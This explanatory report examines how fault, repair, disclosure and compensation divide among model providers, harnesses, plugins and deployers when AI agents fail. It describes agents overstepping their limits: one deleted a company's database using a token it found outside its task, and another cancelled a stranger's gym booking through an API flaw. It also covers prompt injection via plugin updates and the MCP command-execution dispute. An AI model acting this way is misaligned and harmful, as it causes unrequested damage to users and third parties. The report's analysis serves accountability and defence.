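# Who must fix, disclose and pay when an AI agent built from several companies' software fails

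## What are the layers of an AI agent, and what is owed after a failure?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, querying a database, sending a message or making a payment. It works out its own steps towards a goal set by a person. One company rarely writes all of this software. The *model provider* trains the language model and supplies it to others. The *harness* is the program that runs the model as an agent. It builds the prompts, calls the tools, holds the permissions and keeps the logs. A *plugin* is an add-on, often from a third party, that gives an agent a new ability or data source. The *deployer* is the organisation or person who puts the agent to work and gives it access to accounts and data. Whoever supplies a component is *upstream*, and whoever builds on it is *downstream*.

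The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that almost all of them depend on a few models, usually with other software layered on top, and that no single entity in such a chain "bears clear responsibility". When an agent pays the wrong account or deletes the wrong files, someone has to repair the flaw, someone has to tell the people who need to know, and someone has to pay for the damage. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, says that blurred boundaries of responsibility slow down all three.

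### One payment, step by step

Suppose an employee at a bookkeeping firm tells the firm's agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The harness first builds a prompt from the employee's request, the firm's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the record of the session. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, does roughly this before every call to the model. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how OpenClaw loads instruction files, earlier conversation and the directions from "skills" (plugins built around written instructions) into the model's input. OpenClaw treats a skill as a trusted source of instructions, even when a third party wrote it.

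The model answers the prompt with a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, and another program carries out the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". Here the model's first request is to check the supplier's tax number, which a plugin does. Many plugins connect to harnesses through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created the standard and has since donated it to a foundation.

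The plugin runs its own code, on the firm's computer or on a remote server, and returns a result, which the harness copies into the next prompt. The model receives only the tool's description and the result, not the plugin's code, so its input doesn't show how the plugin produced the result. The model then emits a second request, for a payment. The harness checks that request against its permission rules, which may allow the payment, refuse it or hold it until a person approves. If the rules allow it, the harness sends the order with the firm's credentials, and to the bank it looks like any other instruction from its customer.

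The harness and the deployer determine whether anyone reviews the payment before it goes out. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call. In standards language, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and is weaker than "MUST". The specification doesn't prescribe how to ask the person for approval.

### Who controls, sees and can change each layer

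Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment (where the agent runs and the systems it can reach). In the bookkeeping example, five parties control these layers.

| Party | Controls | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and, for a hosted model, the servers that run it | Prompts and answers that pass through its servers; nothing if the deployer runs the model itself | How readily the model follows planted instructions, but not the deployer's permissions |
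| Harness developer | The code that builds prompts, checks tool calls and writes logs | Whole sessions if it hosts the harness; little if the customer runs it | Default permissions, approval rules, the plugins in its starter template |
| Plugin author | The plugin's code, description and updates | The requests that reach the plugin | What the plugin returns, from one day to the next |
| Deployer | The choice of model, harness and plugins; the credentials | Session logs and the effects on its own accounts | Permissions, plugins, and whether the agent runs at all |
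| Operator of the outside system, such as the bank | Its own accounts and checks | An order with valid credentials | Limits on orders, and whether to execute them |

The plugin author sees very little of the conversation. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host, which is the application that contains the harness, keeps the full conversation. A plugin receives only the context it needs and cannot look into other plugins. But these limits do not restrict what a plugin's answer can do once the harness has copied it into the prompt. The answer may contain a *prompt injection*, which is text in material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. A tax-number plugin with no access to the bank can cause a payment this way, because the harness has that access. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors traffic for them, but concedes that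 even together its safeguards "are not a guarantee".

Inspecting a plugin at installation is not enough either, because MCP allows a plugin's list of tools to change over time. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, describe the "rug-pull" attack, in which a tool changes after the deployer has vetted it but is still trusted.

Gertler and colleagues also separate two controls inside the harness that a buyer might lump together as "security". The sandbox sets the technical limits on the files, networks and processes the agent can reach. The permission rules determine which actions within those limits go ahead without approval. An agent can therefore delete a folder it was allowed to access, even when the sandbox is working correctly.

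A model provider can test its model, but not in every harness that customers will run it in, and the harness makes a large difference. On one set of 50 programming tasks that Gertler and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. More broadly, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model is used with particular tools in a particular environment. It also says that some safeguards belong in the model. One example is preventing the model from reproducing sensitive training data, which every product built on it would otherwise have to do separately.

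Real products are messier than the table. Anthropic runs certain tools, web search among them, on its own servers, so there the model provider also executes the tool call. A harness can have two authors. According to OpenClaw's *Agent harness core ownership*, the core program normally prepares the credentials, the tool policy and the session record, and a separate plug-in then runs the prepared attempt. (OpenClaw's documentation reserves the word "harness" for that plug-in, which is a narrower sense than the usual one.)

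No one in the chain sees the whole system. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know how their models can fail but not how customers will use them. The organisations that use an agent know their own use best but may not know about weaknesses that someone upstream has already found. The records are scattered too. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language-model applications, matches each actor with the documents through which others can hold it to account: evaluation reports for the model provider, application logs for the application's developer, and complaints and reports of harm for the people affected.

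Such records have become technically easier to join. Under the 2026 version of MCP, one trace can follow a tool call from the host through the plugin to whatever the plugin calls next (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but someone still has to keep the trace. Whether anyone can reconstruct the agent's behaviour afterwards depends on how the harness stores the session, meaning the ordered record of outputs, tool calls and results (Liu, 2026).

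### The case of the bookkeeping firm

In this invented case, the bookkeeping firm runs its agent on harness H with model M. The firm built the agent from H's starter template, which already included plugin P, which checks tax numbers. P is an *inherited component*, meaning software that came with something the product was built on, or software whose upkeep has passed to a new owner. P fits both descriptions because it came with the template and its original author has handed it over to someone else.

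An update then causes P to return hidden instructions along with its answer about the tax number. The agent follows them and pays 60,000 to the wrong account, exposes the records of 400 clients, and destroys one private client's personal files, which cost 5,000 to restore. Amounts are in dollars where American law applies and in euros where European law applies.

Several important facts remain open. The new owner may have written the hidden text, or an intruder may have slipped it into the update. H's developer may or may not have looked at P since the handover. The firm may have let the agent pay any sum unsupervised, or an employee may have clicked "approve" without reading.

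### Cause, fault and liability

In the simplest sense, a party causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. By that test nearly everyone in the case is a cause, so causation alone does not single anyone out. The money would still be in the account if P's update had been clean, if M had ignored the hidden text, if H's template had left P out, or if the firm had never given the agent the power to pay.

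In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) follows a task through user, harness, model and tools in nine steps. Each step applies the rule that whoever receives an output is free to refuse it, and so is responsible for acting on it. Under this rule, the harness is responsible for accepting a false result from a plugin or carrying out a foolish proposal from the model. The end user has the final responsibility for using the chain at all.

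This does single someone out, and it suits the harness, which is the last check before the bank. But it assumes that the receiver can tell a bad output from a good one. A prompt injection succeeds because the model fails to tell them apart, and a firm that has never heard of P has had no real chance to refuse it. Burgess partly allows for this objection by accepting that evidence of negligent policies by the supplier or the receiver might shift the balance of blame.

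A party that causes harm is at fault only if it failed to take the care it should have taken or did the harm on purpose. Reed and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, hold that a responsible party must have knowledge and control at the same time. If P's new owner planted the text, it had both and is clearly at fault. M's provider knew that prompt injections happen but probably knew nothing about P. The firm's responsibility is harder to judge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) assigns operational responsibility to the deployer, because the deployer selects the models and tools and provides the credentials. The firm did provide the credentials, but it selected P only in the sense that it did not remove it.

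It is also possible that nobody is at fault. Reed and colleagues note that a risk can come from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and that it can stay invisible until the agent is in use. Each supplier might then have taken reasonable care over its own part.

Liability is a legal obligation to answer for the harm, usually by paying, and it does not always depend on fault. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, set out the main forms in American law. Under *negligence*, which depends on fault, a party is liable if it did not use reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the court does not consider how careful the manufacturer was. Under *vicarious liability*, one party, typically an employer, pays for the wrongs of another who was acting for it. A company can therefore owe money without being at fault. A careless supplier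 can also avoid liability, for instance where a contract validly excludes the claim.

### Repair, disclosure and compensation

The duty to repair is a duty to stop the flaw from doing further harm. It makes sense only for a party that can change something, and several can here. The firm can remove P in a few minutes, but that protects only the firm. H's developer can take P out of the template and warn against the bad version. P's new owner can withdraw the update, although an owner who planted the text is unlikely to do so voluntarily. M's provider can train the model to resist such text, which takes longer but also helps against other plugins. The party best placed to make a repair may have done nothing wrong.

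Disclosure depends on who knows what. The firm will probably notice first, when the payment turns up on a bank statement, but it cannot find the other businesses that started from H's template. H's developer may have a list of them. The usual practice for the flaw itself is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (CVD), in which the finder reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes it on an agreed date. An authorised body can assign the flaw a *CVE*, a public identifier for one software vulnerability, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. The 400 clients need a separate message saying which of their records got out and what they should do, and the firm has their addresses.

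Compensation covers the 60,000, the 5,000 for the files and whatever the exposure of the records costs. The private client has probably dealt only with the bookkeeping firm and never heard of H, M or P, so the firm is the obvious first target of a claim, although it can't rewrite the model or the plugin. *Regulating AI Agents* warns against leaving responsibility with a party in this position. It notes that software suppliers have in some settings pushed the management of risk onto end users, and that this can work badly when the responsible party lacks practical control.

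The law can impose *joint and several liability*, which lets the injured person recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. The party that pays must then recover the others' shares from them through a claim of *recourse*. If the firm pays and P's new owner has disappeared, the firm may have a strong claim against that owner but collect nothing.

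## How can one tell which layer caused a failure?

In April 2026, two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did damage their users had not asked for. One deleted a company's database, and the other reportedly cancelled a stranger's place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agents shared a model but ran in different harnesses and acted on different outside systems, so comparing them helps to separate the model's part in the failures from that of the other layers.

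### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to handle reservations and payments. It stored its data with Railway, a hosting company, and used Cursor, a coding tool, as the agent's harness. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes away from the live system. It found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. For that it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single deletion request. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database, which was on that volume, along with the backups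 attached to the volume.

On Saturday morning, rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes this last point in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that this token had access to the whole account. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access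 than the work required.

Railway also had a safeguard that did not apply to the request. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the deletion waited 48 hours and the customer could undo it. Deletions through the API, the interface through which programs send commands, took effect at once. Crane wants destructive commands to need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. A simple "are you sure?" would do little in an API because the agent could answer it, but a delay gives the customer time to undo the deletion whether a person or an agent requested it.

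People needed that delay as well. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer used the same API command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and deleted the wrong one. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer's post about the loss, mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and bypassed the 48-hour window. When Crane later reported his own loss, Railway's chief executive answered, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible," although an employee already knew that it was.

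Crane also complained that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data they were meant to protect. Railway's documentation page *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. By 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The harm was therefore several days of disruption and emergency work rather than the permanent loss Crane first described.

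Railway then changed its own layer so that deletions through the API wait 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents the delay as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups and will review how customers create tokens.

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's because they affected every customer with live data. He also pointed out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules were both supposed to prevent such commands. He left the question of the model's share of the blame for later. His critics pointed to PocketOS's own part in the failure. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* traces the loss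 partly to the decision to give an agent access to production code. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user wrote that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key "in a random file".

PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes a reply in which Crane admitted, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." But he compared his suppliers to a carmaker that charges for airbags and doesn't fit them. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

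### The gym booking

Andrew Bird, who runs a document-processing company in Melbourne, used an OpenClaw agent to book popular gym classes. As Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, the agent found that the booking system's API did not properly check users' permissions, so it could book classes months before they opened and cancel other members' reservations.

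According to a BBC report, which SigmaLive republished as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, the agent first booked classes months ahead. Bird then wondered whether it could move him up the waiting list for a coming class. The agent replied that it had tested a cancellation on the person in first place, that the cancellation "actually went through", and that Bird had moved from fourth to third. Bird asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not. He had it write the gym a report on the vulnerability.

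Unlike the PocketOS agent, Bird's agent did not go looking for someone else's key. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) notes that Bird had given the agent permission to act for him, and that the booking system had no safeguard against one user cancelling another's reservation. Bird also did not tell the agent to wait for someone ahead of him to leave the waiting list, which is the only way to move up. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber-security agency, treated the case as an example of *specification gaming*, in which an agent meets its stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. ASD (2026) listed ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the things that make this more likely. It advised users to review and approve what their agents do, and online services to look for weaknesses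 in their software and authenticate users properly.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* names Anthropic, OpenClaw's creator Peter Steinberger and Bird among the parties allegedly involved. TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* says the gym could also be to blame and that there is little settled law for deciding which of them is.

### What the "but for" test finds

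The simple test of causation in the bookkeeping case was whether the harm would have happened without a party's conduct. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. The table applies it to PocketOS and has no row for a plugin because the agent wrote the request to Railway itself.

| Layer | Contribution | Change that would have prevented the loss | Record that could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Anthropic) | Produced a deletion command without checking what the volume held | Asking the user first | The model's inputs and outputs, with its version |
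| Harness (Cursor) | Ran the command | Blocking it, or holding it for approval | The session, the tool calls and the permission settings |
| Deployer (PocketOS) | Kept a powerful token where the agent could read it | Keeping the token off that computer | File history and the project's rules |
| Outside system (Railway) | Accepted the token and deleted the volume at once | A 48-hour delay | The API request, the token's scope and the time |

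All four rows pass the test, so it identifies four causes. This is correct, because the loss would not have happened if any one of them had been missing. It also explains why the public argument settled nothing. Crane could truthfully say that Railway's delay would have saved his data, and his critics that moving the token would have saved it too.

The result depends on what one imagines each company doing instead. Without Cursor, PocketOS might have used another company's agent with the same outcome, so the more useful comparison is with a version of Cursor that held the command for approval. Similarly, the question for Anthropic is whether a more cautious model would have stopped at the mismatched credential. The 13 April episode is most helpful for Railway's row, because the same API command destroyed live data then with no sign of an agent. This suggests that immediate deletion was dangerous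 even without an agent, though it cannot show that PocketOS would have lost anything without one.

The "but for" test can also miss a cause. In a variant of the bookkeeping case from the first section, plugin P's answer contains a false bank account number for the supplier. Model M follows the hidden text and puts the false number in its payment order. Harness H is also faulty, because it fills in bank details straight from whatever P returns. Once P has supplied the number, either failure is enough to misdirect the payment, so removing only one of them would not prevent the error. The test therefore counts neither failure as a cause, and only P is left.

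Legal theorists address this problem with the NESS test, which counts a failure as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. P and M together were sufficient, but P without M was not, so M is a cause. By the same reasoning, H is also a cause.

### Dividing the contribution by Shapley values

When several parties count as causes, the *Shapley value* is one way to measure how much each contributed. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. The calculation treats the failures as arriving one at a time and gives full credit to the one that completes the harm. It then averages each failure's credit over every possible order of arrival.

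Three failures can arrive in six orders. In the variant just described, the harm needs P and either M or H:

| Order of arrival | Failure that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| P, M, H | M |
| P, H, M | H |
| M, P, H | P |
| M, H, P | P |
| H, P, M | P |
| H, M, P | P |

P completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. M and H each complete it in one order, so each has a share of 1/6. If the misdirected payment is 60,000, P's share is 40,000 and M and H's shares are 10,000 each.

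Now suppose the harm occurs only if P plants the text, M follows it, and H sends the payment without asking anyone. Whichever of these three failures is added last completes the harm. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each share is 1/3, or 20,000.

In general, let $N$ be the set of $n$ parties, and let $v(S)$ equal 1 if the failures of the group $S$ are enough for the harm and 0 if they are not. The share of party $i$ is

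$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket equals 1 only when adding party $i$'s failure makes a harmless group of failures harmful. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

These numbers measure the role each party's failure played in the accident, not how much the party was at fault. A party that took every reasonable precaution gets the same share as one that ignored a year of warnings if their failures played the same role. The 1/3 share would not change even if P's new owner planted the text on purpose. In the PocketOS table, every party gets 1/4 because the loss required all four contributions, but neither Crane nor his critics would call that a fair account of who behaved badly. Courts that divide a loss also consider how each party behaved.

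The shares depend on which parties are listed. In the first example, the payment also needed the bookkeeping firm's decision to let the agent pay unsupervised. If the firm is added to the list for that reason, P and the firm get 5/12 each, and M and H get 1/12 each. P's share falls from 2/3 although nothing about P has changed. A supplier who wanted a smaller share would have a reason to argue for a longer list.

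### The agent's explanation and the logs

All of these calculations assume that someone knows what happened. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and it wrote what he called a confession. It began with a capitalised rule against guessing, then listed the agent's lapses: it had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked the volume's identifier, and had not read Railway's documentation.

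The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by continuing its input. Here that input would have included the earlier session, the safety rules and a question from an owner who had just lost his data. The model has at best limited and unreliable access to the computation behind its earlier command. An explanation that fits the transcript will sound right even if it doesn't describe what produced the command, and a question that presupposes wrongdoing makes an apology more likely.

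Parts of the confession are still useful as leads, because other records can confirm them. The session log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the command, and whether it looked up which environments used the volume. Crane compared the rules the agent quoted with Cursor's published instructions and his own project rules, and found them consistent. But no log of tool calls can confirm that the agent "guessed" that the deletion would stay within staging. Reasoning text the model wrote before the command would be better evidence, if the harness kept it. Such text can also leave out what mattered, though.

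The gym case depends even more on an agent's own report. In the BBC's account, the evidence that the agent removed another member is a message it sent to Bird. In his post, Bird said only that the agent could cancel other people's reservations. He later deleted the post and declined to talk to the BBC. The booking system's records would show whether a cancellation took place, when, and from whose account.

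No single log would have been enough in the PocketOS case either. Abdelwahab says that Railway's API treated the request the same as one from an ordinary script, so Railway's log alone may not distinguish an agent from a person. Cursor's session record can show that the command left the computer, but not what Railway allowed the token to do. For agents that do use plugins, the plugin's author holds the records of the requests the plugin received, the answers it gave and the version that was running. That version history is essential in the bookkeeping case, where the plugin's author also has the most to hide.

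In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, Losey urges lawyers who handle electronic evidence to preserve the raw logs and their context, meaning the model's version, the permissions active at the time, the messages, the tool calls and the decisions people made in response. He also distinguishes reasoning traces, which record a model's working as it chooses an action, from messages that an agent leaves for other agents. A name on such a message does not prove which agent wrote it.

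With good enough records, an investigator can test how changing one layer would have affected the outcome. The investigator rebuilds the session in an isolated copy of the system, changes that layer and lets the agent proceed. A model may respond differently each time, so one rerun proves little. Suppose that 100 reruns of the bookkeeping session as it happened produce the wrong payment 80 times. With a clean version of P, 100 reruns never produce it, and with a version of M trained harder against prompt injection, they produce it 20 times. P then raised the probability of the harm by 0.8 and M by 0.6. These figures add up to more than 1 because most of the wrong payments needed both failures. The test is possible only while the old model version and the old plugin still exist and somebody can reproduce the state of the outside systems.

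### Automatic failure attribution

Researchers have tried using language models to read failure logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The paper's definition of the decisive step amounts to a "but for" test, since it is the earliest step in the log whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

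The best method in the study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Giving the model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through the log step by step worked better for finding the step. The study used models such as GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so its scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. Its task is also narrower than the one a court or an insurer would face, because identifying the agent that went wrong does not identify the company responsible. All the agents in a system may run on one provider's model inside another company's harness.

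Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, present a monitor meant to warn of failure while an agent is still working. It converts the agent's log into a standard sequence of steps, groups the steps into recurring patterns and estimates the risk of failure from the part of the run completed so far. They tested it on four existing sets of agent tasks (WebArena, TAU2Bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench). The trained monitors identified failing runs much better than random scoring or a language model not trained for the task.

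One version of the monitor sorts behaviour into states that a person can read. In WebArena's web-browsing tasks, the failure risk was 0.857 when the agent returned to the home page early in the run. It was 0.510 for a badly targeted search query, typically made a quarter of the way through, and 0.434 for leaving the site to use an external search engine. For a search that suited the task, the risk was only 0.038.

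Hu and colleagues use these states to assign responsibility. They attribute the bad search query to the skill's developer, for not specifying where to search, and the external search to the platform's operator, for not restricting navigation. The monitor's scores do not establish either claim. A risk of 0.510 means that failure often follows such a query, but the agent may search badly because it has already gone wrong, and the model may have written a bad query even though the skill was well written. To find out, someone would have to rewrite the skill and run the tasks again.

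### The responsibility tensor

The same paper proposes a formula for turning causal evidence into shares of responsibility. It starts from the difference that the reruns above measure. The causal contribution of a party $p$ is

$$\kappa = P_{\text{actual}} - P_{\text{without } p}.$$

The first term is the probability of the harm in the run as it happened. The second is its probability in the same run with $p$'s own decisions removed or made harmless. $p$'s share is proportional to $\kappa$ if a reasonably informed actor in $p$'s role should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. This standard is objective, so a supplier that failed to test its product cannot avoid its share by claiming ignorance. Any share not assigned to the individual parties goes to institutions, such as standards bodies or certifiers, that could have closed the gap and did not.

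The *responsibility tensor* is a three-way table that breaks these shares down by party, harm and kind of responsibility. Hu and colleagues discuss eight kinds: law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. In the bookkeeping case, five parties and three harms (the payment, the exposed records and the deleted files) would give 120 entries, each between 0 and 1. Combining the entries using one weight per kind gives each party a single share of responsibility for each harm.

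The foreseeability test improves on the Shapley value, which ignores what anyone knew. On the rerun figures above, the shares of P's owner and M's provider are in the ratio 4 to 3 if both should have foreseen the harm. If an intruder slipped the text into P's update in a way the owner could not have foreseen, the owner's share falls to zero.

But the formula does not determine who bears that share. M's provider might bear more, or the institutions might. Hu and colleagues define the individual shares only in proportion to one another and the institutional share as whatever remains, so many different divisions fit both definitions.

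The causal measure also has the same flaw as the "but for" test. In the variant where M's failure and H's failure were each enough to cause the harm once P had supplied the false number, removing either one leaves the probability of harm unchanged. So $\kappa$ is zero for both, and both escape responsibility even if they foresaw the danger. The proposal's rule against evasion doesn't help, because it applies only to parties whose $\kappa$ is above zero. The Shapley value handles this case better.

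Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes $\kappa$ directly and call it "a theoretical anchor". They also accept that people must judge foreseeability and choose the weights, and that communities will choose differently. They argue that writing the weights down at least makes the disagreement visible, and they want the parties to do this before an agent goes into use. The bookkeeping firm would have to agree on weights with the suppliers of M, H and P before the first invoice, and then persuade P's new owner to accept terms that its predecessor had signed.

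## Who should repair a flaw that several layers could repair?

Which layers contributed to a failure and which should change are separate questions. Railway's API worked as designed when it deleted PocketOS's database, but Railway still added a 48-hour delay, which protected all its customers. By contrast, in a dispute over the Model Context Protocol that became public the same month, Anthropic declined to change the shared code, leaving repairs to the companies that had built products on it.

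### How MCP's software kits start local programs

When an MCP plugin runs on the same computer as the harness, the harness starts it by running a command and then exchanges messages with it over STDIO (standard input and output). Most developers take the code for this from a software development kit (SDK) that the MCP project publishes for Python, TypeScript and other languages. The SDK runs whatever command the product's configuration contains.

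That is normal when the computer's owner chose the command. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* started the dispute in April 2026 by describing products that let an outsider choose it, and so run commands on someone else's machine. Some had a settings page where strangers could add a plugin. In some coding assistants, hostile text could make the agent change its own configuration. OX, a software-security company, called this an architectural decision rather than a coding error, because everyone who built on the SDKs inherited it.

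OX put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures are best read as upper limits, because one team's automatic builds can account for many downloads and an installation is at risk only if an outsider can influence the command it runs. OX also had a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells tools that look for this pattern in customers' code. Its direct tests are stronger evidence. The researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms, and nine of the eleven plugin directories they tried accepted a malicious test plugin.

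OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVEs in separate downstream products, including LiteLLM, Flowise, DocsGPT and the coding tool Windsurf. It also lists five that other researchers reported one at a time in 2025 and 2026. A CVE does not oblige anyone to repair the flaw. Of the ten products in OX's first summary, three had a patch, one had added a warning, and OX marked the other six only as "reported".

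OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs in one of two ways. With *manifest-only execution*, an SDK would start only programs declared in advance in a file. With an *allowlist*, it would accept only approved commands. OX argued that either change would instantly protect every downstream product.

### What Anthropic said, and the case for each side

According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the only word Anthropic stated on the record about the flaw was "expected". OX reports that Anthropic considers STDIO's way of starting programs a secure default and checking the input the developer's job. OX also reports that Anthropic did not object to publication. Anthropic issued no separate statement and did not respond to VentureBeat's request for comment.

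The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security policy supports the same conclusion. It lists intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities, and warns that the SDK's STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". The reasoning is that a malicious plugin is already running its own code once the harness has started it, so the SDK cannot protect the harness from it. This is sound for a hostile plugin, but in many of OX's cases the problem arose earlier, when a stranger could decide what the harness would start.

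A developer of agent harnesses made the best case for Anthropic in a reader comment under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The developer argued that STDIO is meant to start local programs, and that if the SDK vetted the command, an attacker who had also written the plugin could move the hostile code into the plugin. OX's results lend this some support. Upsonic and Flowise had already limited their users to a few approved programs, but OX bypassed both restrictions because the approved programs could run other commands. An allowlist in the SDK might have failed in the same way for every user of the SDK at once.

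The best argument for OX is how often the mistake recurred. Seventeen products had a version of it, counting those in earlier reports, and one was MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. Each developer could have avoided the mistake, but when this many make it with the same function, the function's design is a likely cause. The commenter's objection is also weaker for a hosted product with an open settings page. An attacker there may control only the configuration, and a short fixed list of permitted plugins would leave little to exploit.

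### "Works as designed" as a reason for refusal

OX got similar answers about twelve other products, including tools from Amazon, NVIDIA and LangChain. Some vendors said their product is meant to run code. Others said their product only carries messages, so the developers who use it must secure what they build. Others said the code runs in a sandbox that contains the damage. OX accepts that a sandbox keeps an attacker away from other users' data, but points out that the attacker can still steal computing power.

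"Works as designed" means that the code does what its developers intended. Whether they should have designed it that way depends on who makes the risky choice and who is harmed by it. The defense is good when people run a command on their own computer and know what it does. It is much weaker when a stranger supplies the command or when users cannot see what they are approving. Most of the coding assistants OX examined require at least one click before they change their configuration, and by the vendors' standards, requiring that click means there is no vulnerability. OX objects that the user may click without knowing what the change contains. Windsurf, which required no click, was the only one of these assistants to receive a CVE from OX's research.

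The MCP project already has a rule about such clicks, which assigns the duty to the harness. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, requires any harness that offers one-click installation of local plugins to show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for approval. Delimarsky concedes that people may approve a hostile command anyway. A consent box also doesn't help when the attacker is the person at the settings page.

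### Who can change MCP

OX addressed its request to Anthropic, which had donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation four months earlier, in December 2025. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the fund's board decides on budgets and new projects, while the existing maintainers keep control of the protocol's technical direction. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* (Reyes, 2026) names the lead maintainers as David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who wrote the consent rule.

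Anthropic kept its influence over MCP. It promised to continue investing in the protocol and maintaining its core infrastructure, and the Agentic AI Foundation identifies one core maintainer, Paul Carleton, as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was still responsible for the SDKs in question. The maintainers had the formal say over the protocol, but Anthropic was well placed to propose a change and write the code for it.

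The maintainers released a major revision of MCP on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to how a harness starts a local program, although an SDK could add a check without a change to the specification. In August, Forkast's *The Model Context Protocol Reaches a Security Inflection Point* (2026) still described a tension between the protocol's design and its vulnerabilities. Forkast also reported that two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, had called STDIO a structural risk in their May and June guidance.

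The July revision weakens one possible defence of the status quo, that a change would break existing products. The maintainers removed the protocol's sessions and told developers who relied on session identifiers to expect some migration work (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They accepted that disruption to make MCP easier to run at scale, so they could accept some for security too.

### One upstream repair or many downstream ones

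If 200 projects inherit a flaw and 80% of them patch it, 40 projects and everyone who uses them stay exposed. Even that patch rate would be much higher than the one in OX's summary, which lists three patches among ten products.

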